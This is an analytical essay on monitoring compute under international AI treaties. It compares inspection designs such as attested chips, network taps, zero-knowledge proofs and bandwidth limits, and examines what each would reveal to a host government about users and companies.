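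Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for precedents in a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties, dated 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution 47 per cent of the time. These institutions relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

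For a treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation that would monitor computing continuously and use inspections as a backstop. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically. They say that in the past, governments have not used their right to demand an inspection when the suspected violator had a powerful ally.

Automatic triggers would avoid that problem, but ordinary faults could cause a false alarm at a large site about two days a week, and an inspectorate could not send a team each time. It would be better for the audit computers to repeat the check on different machines first and to involve people only if it failed again. Those people would need considerable expertise. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put existing agencies' inspector salaries at $80,000 to $130,000, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn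 $500,000 to $3 million.

If an agreement between the United States and China followed precedent, inspectors would probably come from each side. Daley instead suggests a jointly governed technical body that would compare reports of chip use with inventories and request managed access when something looked wrong. This seems better for handling ambiguous results, because a rival's inspectors would have an incentive to use every fault as a reason to see more, while the operator's government would have an incentive to explain away every violation as a fault.

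### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban negotiations of 1963 show how hard it can be to agree on this in advance. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and according to Daley, neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

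Opponents of a test ban also exploited a real technical weakness. A country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical this would be. Opponents assumed the conditions most favourable to cheating, while supporters stressed how difficult muffling was and what would happen to a country caught doing it. Hidden data centres could lead to a similar dispute in a debate about AI.

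Daley expects such doubts to reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. Critics at home use the resulting uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which require more access and increase the fear of spying. An information barrier could slow this cycle if the inspected party could confirm what the system collected, kept and disclosed, a quality Daley calls "filterability". Daley still considers it conjecture that monitoring of AI chips can achieve this against a hostile state.

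Joint experiments could settle some of the technical arguments early. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the 1996 ban on all nuclear tests. Daley wants governments, AI companies and chip makers to do similar work in much shorter cycles, measuring what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. They could also show how often a compliant data centre fails a check. Governments would still have to agree on how many inspections those failures justify, and in 1963 Moscow and Washington could not agree on the number of inspections for a full test ban.

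## What a host government could learn from each design

An inspection agreement settles what two governments may learn about each other, but it may not settle what each can learn about the companies and people on its own territory. That omission did no harm in warhead inspections, but in a data centre it leaves companies and users exposed to the host government.

AI monitoring could still report compliance without giving that government usable data about people's work, but this is much easier for some rules than for others. Inspectors can check the number of chips without any records of the work. To check a rule about what people use AI for, a machine has to read what they write. Attested software could do this without keeping the text, provided both sides trusted the chips. Cankaya's network taps don't require that trust, but the operator then has to store the text.

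More than one government may have power over the same machines. Ansari cites three levels of control over computing: the country where the data centre stands, the nationality of the company that provides the service, and the nationality of the chip maker. A hospital in Kenya might use an American company's AI service that runs on Nvidia chips in Ireland. Irish authorities could enter the data centre, while the US government could pressure the company and Nvidia, so a safeguard against one government might not work against the other.

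### Who holds the records

The table compares AVNG with three designs for AI monitoring and with the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Under the treaty, people would read the records of medium-sized training runs, so it shows what monitoring could look like without an information barrier.

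| Design | Who can see raw data | Where records stay, and for how long | Who writes the rule | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVNG | Nobody, in secure mode | Nowhere, since the memory loses its contents when the power goes off | The parties, before construction | Everyone who can see the lamps |
| Attested chips | Nobody, if the protected area holds | A compliance log, plus conversations if the software saves them | The parties, who approve the software | Anyone with permission to request the chips' reports |
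| Network taps and audit room | The operator, and the audit computers for sampled jobs | Plain records with the operator, for as long as the agreement requires | The parties, who can add new programs later | The inspector and the operator |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The operator | With the operator, at least until it has made the proof | The parties, and the operator must know the test | Anyone who receives the proof |
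| Draft treaty | The operator, international staff and probably the host government | At the training site, and inspectors may not take data away | An international body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | The international body, the United States and China |

If a government can give the operator orders, what it can learn depends more on where the records are kept than on who receives the verdict. AVNG left no records for a government to demand, because its watchdog cut the power if anyone opened a door.

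Attested chips could come close to this. A government that ordered the operator to hand over conversations would get only what the protected software releases. Gloria Z would extend this to identity checks. A separate organisation could confirm that a user is an adult or has permission to use a model, without the service or an auditor needing to connect the user's name with the text. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports that critics have called ordinary identity checks for cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules, a problem this arrangement would avoid.

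The host government might still try to single out one person by making the operator send their requests to a machine with different software. Gloria Z suggests publishing every version of the software in a public log, so that nobody can secretly prepare a special version for one user. Relays that hide where requests come from would also help. These defences could fail if a government got the chip maker to vouch for a false attestation. Ansari also finds no regulatory framework yet for requiring attestation in a form that protects privacy.

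Network taps don't depend on the chip maker's honesty, but they expose users more, because the operator has to keep unencrypted copies of the traffic. Zero-knowledge proofs would keep those copies off the inspector's computers, but the operator would still need the copies to produce the proofs. A design that a rival state finds easier to trust can therefore leave more user data for the host government to demand.

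The draft treaty would expose developers most directly. Before any training run above 10^22 operations, the host state would have to report the run, including all the training code and data. Staff of the international body could examine the code and data under supervision, with a log of who had seen what. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and they could not remove data or storage devices. Scher and colleagues intend these restrictions to protect personal and medical information, bank records and trade secrets. But the restrictions apply to the international staff and inspectors, while the host government files the report, so a developer would presumably have to show its own government everything first.

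### Wiped measurements and stored conversations

AVNG could erase every measurement because plutonium lasts. If anyone doubted a result, the parties could measure the same container again a year later. A chatbot's answer takes seconds, and afterwards nobody can examine the job without a record of it, so Cankaya's design has to store records.

Stored records would let a later government search old conversations for things that were legal when people wrote them. Someone who asked a chatbot in 2027 how to organise a strike could come under suspicion in 2030 if the law had changed. The government would not need the inspector's consent, because the operator's storage is outside the audit room and the government could bring its own search program. By contrast, even a new law would not have let a government recover a gamma spectrum that AVNG had erased.

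A deletion date would reduce this risk. In the earlier example, a site answers 17 billion requests a day and the inspector checks 3,000 of them, which comes to about 1.1 million of 6.2 trillion requests a year. If the inspector had to choose each sample within 30 days, the operator could delete the rest after that. It would then hold about a sixtieth of what it would have stored after five years without deletion.

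Deleting records early would prevent the inspector from rechecking most old jobs, and Cankaya counts on those rechecks to deter cheating. A reasonable compromise would be to keep records of large training runs for years and delete users' conversations after weeks. Most proposed agreements mainly restrict training, and conversations are the records a government could most easily use against individuals. Training data can also include conversations, so the longer period would need exceptions.

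Deletion also can't protect users from a government that is already asking for records, because the operator could copy everything on the 29th day and nobody can prove that no copy exists. The two-lock store that American scientists suggested for warhead templates would partly help. The operator could encrypt its stored records so that opening them required one key from the operator and another from the foreign inspector. The host government could then not open old records by pressuring the operator alone. But the operator handles the text before encrypting it, so it could still copy new conversations on the government's orders.

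Another option is to store much less. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes an automated system that would keep and inspect logs only when a highly precise filter detected particular kinds of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. The filter would have to be extraordinarily precise. Suppose that 170 of the 17 billion daily requests involve such misuse, and that the filter catches all of them but also flags one in a million harmless requests. It would save 17,000 harmless conversations a day, or 100 for every case of misuse. For nine out of ten saved conversations to involve misuse, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 900 million.

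Even the worse filter would keep only about one in a million conversations, which is far better than keeping them all. The paper still expresses doubt that monitoring on the required scale would be legally and commercially viable. Whoever defined "misuse" would decide whose conversations the system kept, much as whoever controlled Apple's list would have decided which photos its scanner found.

### Seven questions about one training run

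A government that never sees a record can still learn a good deal from the verdicts if it can choose the questions. Suppose a company's latest training run used 3 × 10^25 operations, and the government knows only that the figure is between 10^25 and 10^27. It can ask whether the run exceeded a threshold, use the answer to narrow the range, and then pick a new threshold that splits what remains. Because the initial range covers a factor of 100, it is best to split by ratio, setting each threshold at the square root of the product of the range's two ends.

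| Question | Threshold (× 10^25) | Answer | Remaining range (× 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Below | 1 to 10 |
| 2 | 3.16 | Below | 1 to 3.16 |
| 3 | 1.78 | Above | 1.78 to 3.16 |
| 4 | 2.37 | Above | 2.37 to 3.16 |
| 5 | 2.74 | Above | 2.74 to 3.16 |
| 6 | 2.94 | Above | 2.94 to 3.16 |
| 7 | 3.05 | Below | 2.94 to 3.05 |

After n answers, the upper end of the range divided by the lower end is

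100^(1/2^n)

For seven answers this is about 1.037, so the government knows the figure to within about 4 per cent. Each "above" or "below" looks harmless, but together the answers reveal roughly what the run cost. Anyone who also knows how capable the finished model is can estimate the efficiency of the company's training methods, which is a valuable trade secret.

If the threshold is fixed, repeating a check on the same run reveals nothing new about its size. But limits on computation have to fall as training methods improve. Suppose the limit starts at 10^25 operations and halves every year, and the inspector rechecks old records each time. A stored run of 2 × 10^24 operations would pass under the first three limits and fail under the fourth, 1.25 × 10^24. Everyone who saw the results would then know the run's size to within a factor of two, although nobody had set out to measure it. The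 parties could avoid this by applying each new limit only to runs that start after the change.

The same precaution would help with other kinds of rule, because an inspectorate that could ask any yes-or-no question about a store of old records could effectively search them.

### A verdict with a name on it

A single answer can be useful to a government if it names a company. A "fail" gives the government a reason to search an office, suspend a licence or demand the underlying records, even if a fault caused it. Ordinary faults could cause a false alarm at a large site about two days a week, so a government that wanted an excuse to investigate an unpopular company would rarely have to wait long. A "pass" also confirms that the company did something large enough to need checking.

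The inspectorate could pool its results instead. If it reported only that one of 20 operators had failed, and all were equally likely to have done so, the chance that any particular operator had failed would be 5 per cent. But the groups would have to stay the same. If one report counted three failures among 20 operators and another counted two among 19 of them over the same period, the operator left out of the second report must have failed. Pooling also hides little in a country with only two or three large AI companies.

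Ansari lists anonymous signals from chips among the ways to protect privacy but says that every such method weakens verification in some respect. Pooling, for example, weakens it because nobody can correct a violation without finding out who committed it. In a treaty between states, the host government would normally have to learn the violator's name eventually, since it promised to prevent violations. The parties could delay this until the audit computers had repeated the check and ruled out a fault. They could also agree that a failed check would not by itself entitle the host government to see users' records.

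### Who can stop a new search

Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could require signatures from every state in a small group before accepting a new rule. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also want chips to require approval from several countries for updates, partly to make it harder for one government to expand surveillance. Under either requirement, a government could not add a search for its critics without other countries' agreement.

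A host government could still bargain with the other signatories. Washington might accept a search that Beijing wanted in return for one of its own, and users could not block the deal because it would not need their signatures. Aarne and Petrie expect a larger and more varied group of signatories to protect better against abuse. But such a group would also take longer to agree, and the state most willing to accept risks could block any new restriction.

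Emergency powers would weaken the protection. Under the draft treaty, the head of the international body could immediately change the limits on computation, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research. The changes would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved them. This power is sensible if someone suddenly discovers a dangerous training method, but in a pass-or-fail system, 30 days would give the head enough time to ask all seven questions in the table.

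Aarne and Petrie also describe a ratchet, under which rules could only become more permissive. This would reassure users that no later update could force their chips to start reporting to someone. But it would also prevent the parties from tightening a limit as training methods improved. They might get most of the benefit by applying the ratchet only to what the system records and reports, while leaving the numerical limits adjustable. A restriction on types of output should be easier to write into software than a ban on "abusive" rules, which Aarne and Petrie expect to be very hard to define.

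Their other main safeguard is consent. They argue that their chips would allow "deliberate verification, not arbitrary surveillance", because the user always knows what the chip is proving and can refuse an illegal demand. But the user here is whoever controls the chips, usually the operator, not the person who typed the question. An operator that depends on the host government for permits and electricity may not feel free to refuse, and the other side might treat a refusal as a sign of cheating.

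All these safeguards apply to the treaty's own machines. Signatures can stop a government from changing the software in the audit room, but the government could still run a different program on the operator's stored copies. Rules about storage would therefore protect users more than rules about signatures.

Foreign inspectors might notice such a search. They would examine every new audit program, and they could ask for a tamper-proof log of each time anyone opened a stored record. A rival government would also have a motive to publicise abuses. But a host government could copy the records somewhere the inspectors have no right to enter, and it might accuse them of espionage if they asked about domestic policing. The inspectors would be there to check compliance with limits on AI, and their own government might not want to risk the agreement over the treatment of the host country's citizens.

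O'Gara and colleagues add domestic safeguards, including judicial review, protection for whistleblowers, public reports and legal or even constitutional limits on what officials may see. They also want the rules reviewed at least once a year. These safeguards could work well in a country with independent courts, but elsewhere users' main protection would be that the data never existed.

### A short step to surveillance?

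The most common objection to private monitoring is that it could easily be turned into monitoring that isn't private. Once every request passes through a filter, a government that wants to read conversations only has to change the filter. Even if the system's designers sincerely want to protect privacy, they may not control it later.

One precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s for telecommunications equipment. According to O'Gara and colleagues, it contained a back door that let government agencies access voice messages once they had established their authority to do so. The government presented it as a way to stop terrorists, but it was never widely used, partly because of concerns about privacy and about weaknesses that could leak messages. The comparison is unfair to the better AI proposals, because Clipper was designed to give officials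 the content of messages, while an information barrier is designed to keep content from them. But Clipper shows that people may reject any chip with a government function, whatever its designers intend.

Monitoring could also spread because of technical progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep up, the smallest group of chips that needs monitoring would have to shrink at the same rate. Their draft starts with groups more powerful than 16 H100s. After three years that would become

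16 / 3^3 ≈ 0.6

of a single H100, and a few years later it would include ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring those morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. This is one of their reasons for restricting AI research as well, so that methods stop improving. However, enforcing that restriction would mean keeping track of thousands or tens of thousands of researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The host government would learn less about people's computers and more about its scientists.

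A barrier that nobody trusts could leave users worse off than one with modest leaks. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if states came to doubt the monitoring of chips, they might demand to see everything the chips do. As a last resort, they might switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. A shutdown would reveal nothing about users, but it would also end the chips' useful work.

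Defenders of monitoring answer that it could also expose misuse by governments. Gloria Z regards mass surveillance in the name of AI safety as one of the worst possible outcomes, but argues that the same attestations could let auditors confirm that a government isn't using AI to spy on people. Suppose an agency says that one of its data centres only translates tax documents. Auditors could read the approved software, then check that every chip there runs it. If some chips were running face recognition instead, their reports would not match the approved software.

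This is better than a promise, but only where the government accepts the audit and the test covers surveillance. Under a treaty that limits training, the test would look for large training runs. A data centre that used a permitted model to analyse the whole population's phone calls would pass, and the barrier would hide what it was doing. O'Gara and colleagues expect governments and armed forces to be especially protective of their own AI work, so the agencies most likely to misuse AI would have the strongest case for an exemption.

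Scher and colleagues reply differently. They concede that parts of their plan could serve an authoritarian government, including the concentration of chips in fewer places and the tracking of researchers. But they see a greater danger if nobody stops the development of superintelligence, because one to ten people could end up controlling it. For a reader who shares their forecast, this argument would justify considerable intrusion. But it doesn't help the reader choose between a monitoring system that stores conversations and one that doesn't, since either might prevent the outcome they fear.

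### What a powerful government would gain

Many governments can already compel an operator to hand over data, so the question is how much the monitoring would add. O'Gara and colleagues consider this unclear because authoritarian governments already use tools such as face recognition and internet censorship. Aarne and Petrie think information technology has already made surveillance fairly easy for any state that wants it. They add that governments convinced of AI's dangers will impose some form of oversight anyway, and that well-designed chips could make that oversight more private.

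A host government that can demand the conversations themselves probably learns little from a verdict of "pass". But monitoring can create records that would not otherwise exist. If an operator would normally delete conversations after a month but has to keep them longer for inspectors, the government can demand the older ones too.

The commitments that stop an operator from deceiving the inspector would also make those records more useful to a host government. At present, an operator that wants to protect a customer might leave out a file or say that it no longer exists. This would be harder if the government had the full set of commitments, because it could check that the operator had handed over everything that passed through the tap, unaltered.

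The host government would also learn where the country's large AI chip clusters are. Within 120 days of the draft treaty taking effect, each state would have to find every chip cluster above the limit and move it to a declared facility. It would then have to send the international body a register of the chips' location, type and number, and update it at least every 90 days. The register would show the government which companies to pressure and where to cut the power, even though it contains no conversations. If the chips also needed government licences to run, the government could switch off a particular customer's chips, a power that Aarne and Petrie warn it could abuse.

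How much a host government would learn from monitoring depends on what it can already access. A government that already stores most of its citizens' communications would gain little from another copy. A government could gain more where companies delete data quickly and courts limit official access, because monitoring would supply information that these protections now keep from it. But a government could end up with less than it can demand now if monitoring encouraged companies to replace ordinary chatbots, whose operators can read the conversations, with attested private services.

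Governments may also want the equipment to regulate companies at home. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the same tools could help with this. Domestic demand could speed up the tools' development, but a system built for a treaty might also remain in use after the treaty ended, when foreign inspectors would no longer have to approve its rules.

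### Checks that need no conversations

Some methods avoid most of these problems because they never examine the content. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. The host government would learn the number of chips but nothing about the work done on them.

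Another proposal is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. In one example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with one another but only very slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection is enough for a chatbot, because text takes up little space, but it is far too slow for ordinary training across many groups, where the chips must constantly send each other updates to the model's weights.

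A rough calculation shows the difference. If each of the 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens a second and a token takes about 18 bits, the group's answers need

128 × 2,000 × 18 ≈ 4.6 million bits a second

Corrections for a model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, come to 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Sending them once over the same connection would take about 40 days, and a training run needs many thousands of such exchanges. A cheater could reduce the traffic by compressing the data or exchanging it less often, so the parties would have to set the limit with a wide margin.

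Inspectors could check the cables and switches without access to the operator's code, and nobody would have to store conversations for them. The method can't enforce rules about fraud or propaganda, and it doesn't stop the 128 chips from training a model by themselves. At half speed, they could finish a training run of 10^24 operations in about six months, but a run of 10^25 would take five years. The host government would learn how many chips the site has and how the operator has connected them, which it could also learn by sending an official to the site.
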